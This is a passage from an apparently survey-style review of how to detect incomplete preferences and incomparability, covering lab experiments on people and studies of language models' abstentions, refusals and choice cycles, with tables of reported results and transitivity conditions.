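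Ties were common in both analyses. In the forced-choice analysis, 83 of the 100 people had at least one tie between different options. This is a good reason to give people a separate way to report ties, since many might otherwise use a general "no preference" answer for them.

Subjects who could defer did so in 7.4 percent of menus, and about half of them deferred at least once. They deferred in about 12 percent of menus with two options but only 4 percent of those with four. When they did choose, they were also more consistent than subjects who could not defer. About 13 percent of them made choices that fitted a complete ranking perfectly, compared with 4 percent of the other group. Among those who could defer, 14 of the 69 who did so were perfectly consistent, compared with 3 of the 66 who never did.

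Some of this advantage is automatic, because a skipped menu can't contradict any other choice. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* adjusts for this by simulating random choices on only the menus each subject answered. The advantage remains after this adjustment.

An experiment by Bouacida gives less support to incomplete preferences. *Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* explains that Bouacida paid subjects a fixed bonus for each additional task they selected from a menu, then assigned them one of the selected tasks at random. Complete and transitive preferences could explain about 40 percent of the choices, and allowing for incomplete preferences did not explain any more. The four tasks make only 11 menus of two or more, so this experiment had fewer opportunities to detect incomparability than one with 50 menus. The bonus may also have led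 people to include tasks they liked slightly less.

### Leaving the choice to chance

Some experiments let people randomise between two options instead of deferring. Suppose one option is a bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours, and the other is a lottery with a stated chance of winning the same prize. As the stated chance rises from 0 to 100 percent, a person with a complete ranking and no liking for randomisation should switch from the bet to the lottery at one point. If she asks for a coin toss at every chance from 40 to 60 percent, the two options can't be tied at all of those chances, because each increase makes the lottery better.

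Cettolin and Riedl (2019) used an urn of this kind in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*. About half of their participants made choices that did not fit models with complete preferences and certainty independence, a standard condition that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred.

According to Halevy and colleagues, a second experiment investigated why these participants had chosen as they did by measuring how much people would pay to randomise. Someone who likes to randomise should be willing to pay something, while someone who has no ranking of the options need not be. About half of these participants behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, and about a third as if they liked to randomise. The rest fitted both explanations.

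Half of a half is about a quarter of all participants. Tilburg University's repository has a different abstract for the same article, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), which reports that about half of the subjects fitted a particular model of incomplete preferences. The lower figure is safer because it excludes people whose behaviour suggests they like randomising. But someone who likes randomising only a little might refuse to pay for it, and the test would then count her as having incomplete preferences.

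Halevy and colleagues wanted a method that makes truthful answers the best strategy, which they say Nielsen and Rigotti's algorithm does not guarantee. They asked people to bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, subjects stated, as a single number or a range, what chance of winning would make a lottery equally attractive. The experimenters then drew a lottery with a random chance of winning. The subject received the lottery if its chance was above her range and the bet if it was below. If the chance fell within her range, she was equally likely to receive either.

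Someone who values the bet at exactly 50 percent could lose out by stating a range of 45 to 55 percent. If the random lottery had a 54 percent chance of winning, she would prefer it to the bet but might receive the bet anyway. Stating a range therefore suggests that a person either can't rank the two or likes to randomise.

To separate these explanations, Halevy and colleagues compared the ranges for both bets with a direct choice between them, in which subjects could also randomise. Many choices fitted ordinary complete preferences based on a single probability estimate. Those that didn't often failed to fit even a very general class of complete preferences that allows people to like randomising. This is strong evidence that some people can't rank the bets, but it concerns uncertainty about facts. Everyone wants to bet on the larger shape, and they could find out which one that is by measuring.

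Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* compares three explanations of why people mix options. Random variation in choice explained most of the mixing, and incomplete preferences explained only a small proportion of observations.

The share of people who appear indecisive varies widely between experiments. The figures for Cohen, Agranov and Cubitt below come from Nielsen and Rigotti's review:

| Experiment | What people could do | Share who did so at least once |
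|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Say "I do not know" and let the experimenter choose | About 10% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Pay to defer | 35% |
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Say "I don't know how I rank" the gambles | 39% |
| Gerasimou | Pay to defer, or select several options | 51% deferred |
| Agranov and Ortoleva | Randomise over a range of values | 50–75% |
| Cubitt and colleagues | Say they were "not sure", but still give a final answer | 87% |

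These percentages measure different things. The experiments used different options and different numbers of questions, and people had different reasons to avoid choosing. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that randomisation is more common than deferral partly because people also randomise to satisfy other preferences, such as a liking for chance.

### What carries over to language models

Researchers can easily give a language model separate answers for "equal" and "cannot rank", and use Nielsen and Rigotti's checks to test how it understands them. If the model says it cannot rank two identical wetlands instead of calling them equal, it isn't using "cannot rank" as intended. Researchers can then remove important facts or needlessly complicate the description to see how readily the model answers "cannot rank" for reasons other than a conflict of values.

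Payment has no clear counterpart in experiments on models. A deferral fee works on people because they want the money and will lose it if they defer. A prompt can describe a fee, but the model doesn't receive or spend anything. Zhou and Ackerman found that models hardly wrote better texts when a favoured outcome was at stake, which is another reason to doubt that promised rewards would make their answers more truthful.

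Deferral also differs for a model because, while a person who waits until the end of an experiment can keep thinking about the choice, a model that answers in a separate conversation each time doesn't return to the question unless the researcher arranges it. Letting the model reason before it answers gives it more opportunity to work out a ranking, but is not the same as letting it pay to postpone the choice.

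Repeated questions are much easier to use with models than with people, because it is hard to prevent learning and memory from affecting people's answers. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, repeatedly showed people the same 15 menus of lotteries without feedback to find out whether participants were learning to choose more consistently or varying their choices because they were indifferent. A language model that starts a new conversation for every question has no record of its earlier answers, so its answers can't change because of learning during the experiment.

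Researchers can make a more direct comparison with a model than Nielsen and Rigotti could make with people. Nielsen and Rigotti had to compare the share of people who reversed a preference with the share of other people who didn't know how to rank the same pair. Researchers can ask a model to choose between the wetland and the paintings 100 times under forced choice and 100 times with the two neutral answers available. By repeating this with other pairs, they can see whether the model's forced choices vary most on the pairs it most often answers that it cannot rank.

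Researchers can also present a language model with every menu they need without tiring it. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) shows that testing for incomplete preferences becomes computationally hard when researchers can't choose the menus. With a model, researchers can add A+ to the menu of A and B and ask which options it would accept, as in Gerasimou's experiment.

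Repeated answers from one language model can't reproduce the finding that 39 percent of people said they didn't know how they ranked at least one pair of options, because that figure describes differences within a population. The share of comparisons that got this answer, 2 to 3 percent in Nielsen and Rigotti's main experiment, is easier to measure for a model. This share also depends on the options, since about half of similar subjects couldn't rank gambles with deliberately complicated payoffs.

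## When a language model declines to choose, does that show incomparability?

A language model can decline to choose in two ways. It abstains when it picks an available answer such as "no preference" or "cannot be compared", and it refuses when it declines without having been given such an answer. Either may mean that the model has no ranking of the options, but models also decline for other reasons, and the wording of a question strongly affects how often they decline.

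### Four reasons for a non-answer

Suppose a model declines to choose between the 10-hectare wetland A and the ten paintings B. It may have no ranking of them, or it may rank them as exactly equal. It may lack a fact it needs, such as where the wetland is. Or it may have been trained to avoid the topic, as models often are with party politics.

A single non-answer fits all four reasons, but they predict different behaviour when the researcher changes the question:

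| Reason for declining | A becomes slightly better | The question adds relevant facts | One option becomes far better, on the same topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking | Still declines | Still declines | Chooses |
| Tie | Chooses | Still declines, unless the facts favour one option | Chooses |
| Missing information | Usually still declines | Chooses | Chooses |
| Trained refusal of the topic | Still declines | Still declines | Still declines |

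A trained refusal depends on the topic, not the options, so it should also disappear when the researcher moves the same trade-off to a harmless setting. The column for a slight improvement repeats the small-improvement test with abstentions in place of even splits.

Another check is to change the wording of the abstention. A model with no ranking should accept "these cannot be compared" and reject "these are equally good". If it accepts whichever neutral phrase it is given, the wording provides little evidence of why it abstained.

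### Gaps in another person's ranking

Researchers can grade an abstention only if they know whether the model should have abstained. They know this when they write the ranking themselves, as Hosseini and colleagues did when they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B on gaps in a fictional person's preferences. The results concern that person's stated preferences, not the models' own.

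The questions came in three formats. The first was free text, with no indication that a question might have no answer. The second added the words "if known" to the question. The third was multiple choice and included the option that there was not enough information to decide.

Some questions were about bundles of items. Suppose a person ranks four dishes in the order pizza, sushi, burgers, tiramisu. On the usual assumption that better items make a better bundle, she prefers pizza and burgers to sushi and tiramisu, because she ranks pizza above sushi and burgers above tiramisu. But her ranking of single dishes doesn't determine whether she prefers pizza and tiramisu to sushi and burgers.

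The models usually named a winner anyway, picking the bundle that contained the highest-ranked single item. Across the four models and three types of ranking, they followed this rule, called lexicographic order, in 80 to 100 percent of open comparisons. In at most 20 percent, they said they couldn't decide, although they answered nearly all the settled comparisons correctly. They followed the rule even when the choice was between one high-ranked item and 20 lower-ranked ones.

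They also rarely mentioned the rule. When Hosseini and colleagues sorted the responses, at most 17 percent of any model's answers stated it as an assumption, while 70 to 100 percent applied it without stating it. A user could not tell that the model had added a preference the person never stated.

The wording of the bundle question may have contributed. It told the models to answer "Can't decide" if there was no preference, but a person can have a preference that the prompt doesn't reveal, so a careful reader might hesitate to give that answer. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four models also ignored an explicit "not enough information" option. GPT-5.2 never chose it on open bundle comparisons, and GPT-OSS-120B chose it 37 percent of the time. Writing the ranking in ordinary sentences instead of a list made no difference to the two models tested that way.

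### Models that always commit and models that give up too early

The results differed when the prompt listed separate comparisons, which settle a pair only if a chain of them connects the two items. The following figures are percentages of correct answers with 150 comparisons among 100 items. When a chain connected the pair, its length was nine.

| Model | Chain exists, free text | Chain exists, multiple choice | No chain, free text | No chain, multiple choice |
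|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

In free text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a winner whether or not the list determined one. GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B labelled most pairs incomparable, including pairs with a chain. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to an incomplete search. Both models found every chain of length three, so they apparently labelled pairs incomparable when they failed to find a longer chain. Testing only pairs without a chain would have made GPT-5.2 appear almost perfect at recognising incomparability.

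Models that wrongly named a winner did so in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually compared how many other items each of the two beat or lost to. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes assumed that the prompt contained a typo. In 40 percent of its wrong choices, Gemini acknowledged that no chain existed but chose an item anyway. A final answer can therefore leave out that the model noticed the gap, so the reasoning text is worth keeping when it is available.

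Adding the "not enough information" option raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on open pairs from 0 to 100 percent but lowered its accuracy on settled pairs from 100 to 33 percent. Warning the models not to assume an answer had a similar effect on bundles. With a general warning, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 0 to 80 percent on open comparisons and fell from 100 to 43 percent on settled ones.

Worked examples helped more, but only with the kind of gap they illustrated. When asked about an item missing from a ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly abstained 97 percent of the time after seeing examples with missing items, but never after seeing examples with bundles. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that prompting moves the error from one kind of question to the other. That is mostly right, although the multiple-choice format helped Gemini 2.5 Pro on open chains without making it worse on settled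 ones.

Another question in the experiment involved ties in the person's ranking. The cut-off for her top choices fell inside a group of tied items, so nothing settled whether a tied item was a top choice. GPT-5.2 answered "uncertain" 63 percent of the time and "yes" the rest. When it was first asked to list the top choices and then allowed to answer only "yes" or "no", it said "yes" 90 percent of the time. The change in format makes the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that removing an abstention option can produce a strong lean towards one answer instead of an even split.

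### Why abstention rates vary so widely

Models usually take a side on moral questions even when nothing forces them to. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), 97.5 percent of free-text answers to moral dilemmas took a side.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on a harder kind of choice. Respondents decided which of two patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependants. When the researchers added the option to flip a coin, people used it in scenarios of every kind, but models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people.

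The researchers also replaced the coin with four other answers, one at a time. These were that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that the patients are too similar, and that the model needs more information. "Too similar" is close to reporting a tie, while asking for information suggests that facts are missing. The models seldom chose any of these answers, though the wording affected how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did. Because the answers never appeared together, the experiment can't show which one a model would choose if offered all four.

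So few abstentions could mean that the models had a ranking for nearly every pair of patients, or that they have a habit of answering. Further training changed the habit easily. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open-weight models on 3,960 human decisions, including some where the person had flipped a coin instead of choosing a patient. None of the models abstained before training, and all four abstained in a substantial share of cases afterwards. But more than 60 percent of their abstentions fell on cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they failed to abstain in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Some mismatch is unavoidable, since different people hesitate over different patients. Still, the models seem to have learned to abstain more often without learning when to abstain.

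The habit of answering may come partly from training data in which, as Benavoli and colleagues object, annotators had to choose.

Models can also go to the opposite extreme. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) describes a pilot study of selfishness that offered three answers, "Self", "Balanced" and "Other". Every model chose "Balanced" every time, so the researchers removed that option. But a balanced answer is not an abstention. If a friend has $100 and the options are to keep it all or donate it all, splitting the money is a third outcome that a chooser may prefer to both. For the fund, the equivalent would be to restore five hectares and five paintings.

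Offering a coin flip has a similar problem, because someone may rank one patient higher and still choose the coin to give both a fair chance, or because they like to randomise. An answer option meant to detect incomparability should therefore describe the comparison without adding another outcome or procedure.

### Abstaining without losing an order

A model can abstain often and still order the options consistently when it does choose. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of conflicting tables about a fictional person, building or event. Each table named a source: a government agency, a newspaper, a private person or a social media user. The researchers measured how much the named sources shifted the probability of each answer. Under forced choice, 11 of the 13 models favored both government agencies and newspapers over both private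 people and social media users.

The researchers then repeated the test with a third answer, "Can't be answered", and varied the order of the tables and answers to control for position. Most models seldom chose this answer, although nothing in the prompt showed which table was right. The three OLMo-2 models assigned it a probability of about 1 percent or less. Qwen2.5 32B was an exception, assigning it 59 percent when the tables named no sources and 46 percent when they did.

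With the third answer available, all 13 models still had transitive preferences among the four sources, and 11 ranked the sources in the same order as before. A single model could easily be transitive by chance, because if each of the six pairs were decided at random, 24 of the 64 possible results (38 percent) would be transitive. But it is hard to explain by chance why all 13 models were.

A model can give about half its probability to abstaining while the rest follows a consistent order, as Qwen2.5 32B does when choosing which source to believe. Abstaining is the correct response to missing information here, so it would be a mistake to infer from it that the model doesn't rank the sources.

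In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, models that chose "Prefer not to answer" more often were not reliably less socially biased in their remaining answers. The experiment always listed this option last, which may have affected how often models chose it, but the lack of a reliable relationship is reason enough not to treat abstention as a sign of neutrality.

### Refusals that follow a ranking

Refusals can express a preference. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) used pairwise choices to measure how five models ranked 72 donation recipients, and also asked the models to rank 36 of them directly. The two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

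In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model which of two recipients a user should donate to, with no option to abstain. When a model refused, they asked again, up to 100 times, and counted the attempts. All five models needed more attempts for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. This pattern would be strange if refusal meant a model had no ranking.

The stated reasons also changed with the ranking. For three models, 51 to 61 percent of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of recipients described the donation as a personal decision, compared with 96 to 99 percent for the highest-ranked quarter. Appeals to neutrality appeared in 27 to 30 percent of refusals for the lowest quarter and 1 or 2 percent for the highest. Another model appealed to neutrality almost regardless of the recipient. A claim to be neutral is therefore weak evidence that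 a model ranks neither option higher.

The correlations don't prove that low preference caused the refusals. A controversial organisation may rank low and also trigger a trained refusal, without one leading to the other. There is some room for near-ties as well. Slama and colleagues found that refusals rose by more than the sum of the separate effects when both recipients ranked low. Their statistical model multiplies the two preference scores to capture this. A tendency to refuse when two recipients are close in the ranking would produce the same positive result, because

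−(x − y)² = −x² − y² + 2xy.

Including the distance between the two scores in the analysis would help separate these explanations.

Refusals are easiest to misread when a model dislikes both options. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 can reply in free text, they often refuse to choose between two harmful tasks, such as writing Holocaust denial and planning the sabotage of nuclear power plants. They do choose when a structured format requires them to answer with one of the two tasks. Both formats give the same results for which tasks the models favour over doing nothing, but often give different results for how strong those preferences are. The missing refusals may not be the only cause of this difference, because free text also gives a model room to reason before it answers.

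A model that refuses both tasks may prefer to do neither, even if it ranks one above the other. In the choice between the wetland and the paintings, by contrast, both options are good and doing nothing is worse than either. Researchers can rule out this explanation by using pairs for which they have checked that the model prefers each option to doing nothing.

### Separate answers for "equal" and "cannot be compared"

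No published experiment on a language model's own choices seems to have offered it "these are equal" and "these cannot be compared" as separate answers, though economists have offered people a similar pair. *Mind the Gap* comes closest. It let models answer "equal preference" or "depends", both when they compared 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and when they chose between actions in concrete dilemmas.

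Models used the two answers very differently. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "depends", while Gemma-3-4B answered "equal preference" in about 70 percent of cases. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly still chose one side. These models seem unlikely to differ so much in how many values they hold exactly equal, so the figures probably reflect different answering habits as well as different rankings.

"Depends" is also a poor proxy for "cannot be compared". Whether truthfulness matters more than privacy depends on the case, so even a model with a complete ranking of concrete cases could answer "depends". In the abstract comparisons, that answer may reflect missing information more often than a conflict of values.

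The neutral answers were still somewhat informative. The study compared each model's ranking of the abstract values with a ranking based on its forced choices in the dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer the abstract questions neutrally and the researchers excluded those answers. The model therefore seems to have answered neutrally on pairs where its forced choices between abstract values had been poor evidence of its wider behaviour. Ties, unranked pairs and weak preferences would all produce this result.

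When neutral answers were also allowed in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to about zero or below for many models. Some models made too few definite choices to support a ranking. Neutral answers therefore make scales harder to build, but they may still be meaningful.

### Controls for an abstention test

A test with separate answers needs pairs for which the researcher already knows the right one. For the wetland and the paintings, these could be:

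| Control pair | Expected answer | What another answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical 10-hectare wetlands | Equal | The model doesn't separate a tie from incomparability |
| A 100-hectare wetland and an otherwise identical 1-hectare one | The larger wetland | A refusal of the topic, or a habit of abstaining |
| A whole river delta and one slightly damaged painting | Probably the delta | A refusal to compare across kinds, however large the difference |
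| Two wetlands of unstated size | More information needed | The model guesses, or mistakes missing facts for incomparability |

Pairs with a clearly better option must be about the same topic as the pairs being tested. If the tested pairs are about whose life to save, a choice between saving one person and saving a hundred people of the same nationality would show whether the model declines to discuss the subject at all.

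The controls should also include some difficult comparisons. GPT-5.2 found short chains without error and gave up on long ones, so easy controls would have missed its mistake. A researcher could describe two wetlands as lists of small plots whose areas the model has to add up. One wetland is larger, so a model that calls them incomparable is responding to the difficulty of the addition, not to a conflict of values.

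The controls also help to interpret an abstention rate. Let r be the rate on the pairs under test and f the rate on pairs with a clearly better option. Suppose the model has a genuine reason to abstain on a share q of the test pairs, and abstains on the others at the rate f. Even if it always abstains when it has a reason, r can't exceed q + (1 − q)f, so

q ≥ (r − f) / (1 − f).

If the model abstains on 60 percent of the test pairs and 20 percent of the controls, it has a reason to abstain on at least half of the test pairs. If it abstains on 60 percent of both, the test provides no evidence that it has a reason to abstain on any of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 67 percent of settled chains in the multiple-choice format. If all those errors were abstentions, a similar abstention rate on a new set of pairs would not be evidence of a reason to abstain. The formula can't distinguish incomparability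 from other genuine reasons to abstain, such as ties and missing facts. It also underestimates how often the model abstains out of habit if the controls are easier than the test pairs.

The position of the answers also matters. "A", "B", "equal" and "cannot be compared" can be listed in 24 orders, but four orders, each shifted one place from the last, are enough to put every answer in every position once. Swapping the two projects as well makes eight versions. The researcher should then reword both neutral answers and repeat the test, because a model that abstains only when the phrase is "it depends" may be responding to the phrase.

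Other instructions can conflict with the offer to abstain. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) describes a user who is indifferent between two options, then asks a model either to report the user's preference or to choose, with or without an "indifferent" answer. The researchers had to drop their usual instruction to pick exactly one option because it would have contradicted some of these menus. Each question should also start a new conversation. Dickerson and colleagues kept earlier answers in the context to match the experiments on people, but this may lead a model to repeat an abstention instead of evaluating the new pair.

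Finally, the researcher has to record refusals separately from cases where the model picks an abstention option it was offered. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) counts a neutral reply to a forced-choice question as support for neither side, which at least avoids counting it as half a vote for each. But a model that ignores four available answers and declines in its own words has done something different from one that selects "cannot be compared", and those words may be the only indication of why it declined.

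## Do cycles in a model's choices point to incomparability?

A chooser with one fixed ranking cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model's forced choices form such a cycle, it may have no ranking of the three options and settle each pair in some other way. Researchers could look for cycles in choices they have already collected. But a mixture of complete rankings or confusion about facts can also produce a cycle, and a model with no ranking at all may never produce one.

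To have three options to compare, suppose the fund could also spend its money on option C, which repairs ten playgrounds.

### Weak and strong transitivity

Because a model's answers vary, researchers state transitivity as a condition on choice probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity ("stochastic" means that chance plays a part) concerns only which option wins most of the time:

if p(A,B) > 1/2 and p(B,C) > 1/2, then p(A,C) > 1/2.

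A cycle violates this condition. Strong stochastic transitivity also restricts how often the options win. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then

p(A,C) ≥ max( p(A,B), p(B,C) ).

Suppose a model chooses the wetland over the paintings 80 percent of the time and the paintings over the playgrounds 70 percent of the time. The strong condition requires it to choose the wetland over the playgrounds at least 80 percent of the time. If it does so only 60 percent of the time, there is no cycle, but the strong condition fails. Si explains that this condition follows from simple scalability. When all three options lie on one line, the distance from the first to the last is at least as large as the distance from the first to the second or from the second to the last.

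Bradley–Terry satisfies the strong condition, as does any other model that gives each option a fixed value plus independent noise from the same distribution. A Thurstone model in which each option has its own variance can violate it. In the earlier example, where the paintings had a very large variance, p(A+,A) was 0.98 and p(A,B) was 0.50, so the strong condition would require p(A+,B) to be at least 0.98, but it was 0.55.

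Such a model still cannot produce a cycle. As Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out, both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone imply the weak condition, because the option with the higher mean always wins more often. The Thurstone model in fact implies slightly more. Let z(A,B) be the difference between two means divided by s(A,B), the standard deviation of the difference between the two values. These standard deviations behave like distances, so s(A,C) is at most s(A,B) + s(B,C). If A has the highest mean and C the lowest, then

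z(A,C) ≥ [ s(A,B)·z(A,B) + s(B,C)·z(B,C) ] / [ s(A,B) + s(B,C) ].

The right-hand side is a weighted average of z(A,B) and z(B,C), so z(A,C) is at least as large as the smaller of them, a property economists call moderate stochastic transitivity. In the example with 80 and 70 percent, the model must therefore choose the wetland over the playgrounds at least 70 percent of the time.

### How complete rankings can produce a cycle

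Chawla and colleagues trace the idea that consistent rankings can add up to a cycle to Ramon Llull, who wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century, and to Condorcet, who formalised it in 1785. In an election, the rankings belong to different voters. For a language model, suppose that it draws one of three rankings, with equal probability, each time it answers:

| Ranking drawn | Picks A over B? | Picks B over C? | Picks C over A? |
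|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Choice probability | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The model has a complete and transitive ranking every time, but its choices form a cycle.

There is a limit to how strong such a cycle can be. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each one agrees with at most two of these three comparisons. In any mixture of orderings, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2. Since p(C,A) = 1 − p(A,C), this is the same as

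p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) ≤ 1.

This mixture condition is a rearrangement of the lower limit on p(A+,B) from the small-improvement test. The cycle in the table is at the limit, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A cycle in which each option beats the next 90 percent of the time gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, so no mixture can produce it. A model could produce it by judging each pair on a different basis, for instance by comparing wetlands with paintings on cost, paintings with playgrounds on age, and playgrounds with wetlands on number of visitors.

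With up to five options, a mixture exists if every triple satisfies the condition in every order. Larger sets have to meet further conditions.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do large language models rank moral values?* that the mixture condition and the weak condition are independent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60 percent of the time, there is a cycle, but a mixture can explain it. If A always beats B and B always beats C, but A beats C only 60 percent of the time, there is no cycle, yet no mixture fits. Checking for cycles therefore doesn't show whether a mixture fits.

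Some people show the same combination. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (Ok and Tserenjigmid, 2023) re-analysed the choices of 26 people in two experiments with gambles. Four of them violated weak transitivity in a way that a mixture could explain.

### What incomparability predicts

If a model has no ranking of the three projects and picks at random, every choice probability is 1/2, which satisfies the weak, strong and mixture conditions. A model that settles unranked pairs by a consistent habit may never produce a cycle either. Incomparability leads to a clear cycle only if the model settles different pairs in ways that no single ranking could produce.

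The small-improvement pattern is more revealing:

p(A+,A) = 1, p(A,B) = 0.5 and p(A+,B) = 0.5.

The pattern violates the strong condition, which requires p(A+,B) to be 1. But it contains no cycle, because only one of the three pairs has a winner. A mixture can also produce this pattern, as the earlier example of a model with two rankings showed.

| Pattern | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Cycle? | Strong condition | Mixture condition |
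|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking, random picking | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | Met | Met |
| Small improvement, with A+, A and B in place of A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | No | Violated | Met |
| Three equally likely rankings | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Yes | Violated | Met |
| Strong cycle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Yes | Violated | Violated |
| Clear winners except between A and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | No | Violated | Violated |

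Whether the small-improvement pattern meets the weak condition depends on how the condition handles exact even splits. Many researchers, including Toyoda, write "at least half" where the definition above has "more than half". In that version, because A wins at least half the time against B, and B wins at least half the time against A+, A must also win at least half the time against A+. It doesn't, so the pattern fails the condition. Using this version means treating an even split as a tie, an assumption the small-improvement argument is meant to challenge. Ok and Tserenjigmid use "more than half" to allow for rational choosers who cannot rank every pair.

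Exact splits are rare in real data, so chance often decides which option comes out ahead. Suppose the true values of p(A,B) and p(A+,B) are both 0.5. In a finite sample, A may come out slightly ahead of B, and B slightly ahead of A+. Since A+ always beats A, this makes a cycle, which happens about a quarter of the time if neither sample is exactly even. The cycle has one decisive result and two narrow ones, but a researcher who counts cycles without looking at the margins would treat it the same as a cycle with three decisive results.

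### How often do models' choices fit one ranking?

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, ran an early test on ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of five gambles from experiments on people. In a typical set, one gamble offered a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00, and each of the others paid a little less with a slightly better chance. They presented each pair in both orders, in six formats and with ten random seeds, which produced 60,000 choices in total. The models had to answer in a single token.

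For each model, gamble set and format, the researchers calculated how strongly the data supported weak transitivity and the mixture condition against a statistical model with no such restriction. They found substantial evidence against a condition in only 11 of these 600 calculations, ten for the mixture condition and one for weak transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which developers have trained further to hold conversations or follow instructions, and 7 came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the question gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

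This is weaker evidence for stable rankings than it seems. As Toyoda notes, a failure to find violations is not positive evidence of transitivity, and the calculations that did not count as violations include inconclusive ones. Pooling the two orders weakens the evidence further, because a model that always named the first gamble would satisfy both conditions. Its pooled choices would even count strongly in favour of a mixture. Song and colleagues report that, with five options, only about 5 percent of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy the mixture condition, so data well inside that region can favour it by a factor of nearly 20. Position bias could be part of the reason the base versions consistently favoured the mixture condition.

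Wasson and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the two orders separate. They asked five newer models which of two situations was morally worse. In one pair, a driver swerves to run over a squirrel and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team. Each situation violates one of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty or sanctity. There were six groups of situations, from more to less severe, and two orders, so each model made 12 sets of 21 choices, for 60 sets in total.

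Because the researchers used first-token probabilities, sampling error cannot explain the results. They also turned reasoning off, so the numbers describe only the models' immediate answers.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | With every pair at 90% or more | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
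| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) |

A set fits one ranking if the model follows that ranking at least half the time on every pair. If a coin flip decided each of the 21 pairs, only 0.24 percent of sets would fit a ranking. The models' choices were therefore much more orderly than chance, though only GPT-5.2 was often decisive.

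### Rankings that reverse with the order of the options

Much of this order depends on the presentation. There were 30 combinations of model and severity, each with two presentation orders, and in 26 of them the two orders gave different rankings or different violations. Under one order, Llama 4 ranked the principles in the fifth severity group, from most to least wrong, as

sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty.

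Under the other order, its ranking was

loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity.

This is the first ranking in reverse, apart from one swap between neighbours. Gemini in the fifth group and Grok in the first also reversed their rankings except for one swap. A model that answers by position can produce this result. Suppose the questions take the principles from a fixed list, and the principle that comes earlier in the list always appears in the first situation. A model that always names the first situation would then reproduce the list as a perfect ranking, and would reverse it when the researchers present the situations in the opposite order.

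Position bias may therefore explain why at least some of the 36 sets fit a ranking. It could also create a cycle if the questions put A before B, B before C, and C before A. So when each pair is shown in only one order, the number of cycles depends partly on which option the researchers put first in each pair.

### A ranking that appears only after averaging

Researchers usually remove position bias by averaging the two orders, but this can create consistency that wasn't in the original choices. Suppose that in one order a model picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and in the other order it picks the opposite option in every pair, each 90 percent of the time. Both sets of choices contain a strong cycle, but their average is 50 percent for every pair, which satisfies every condition in this section.

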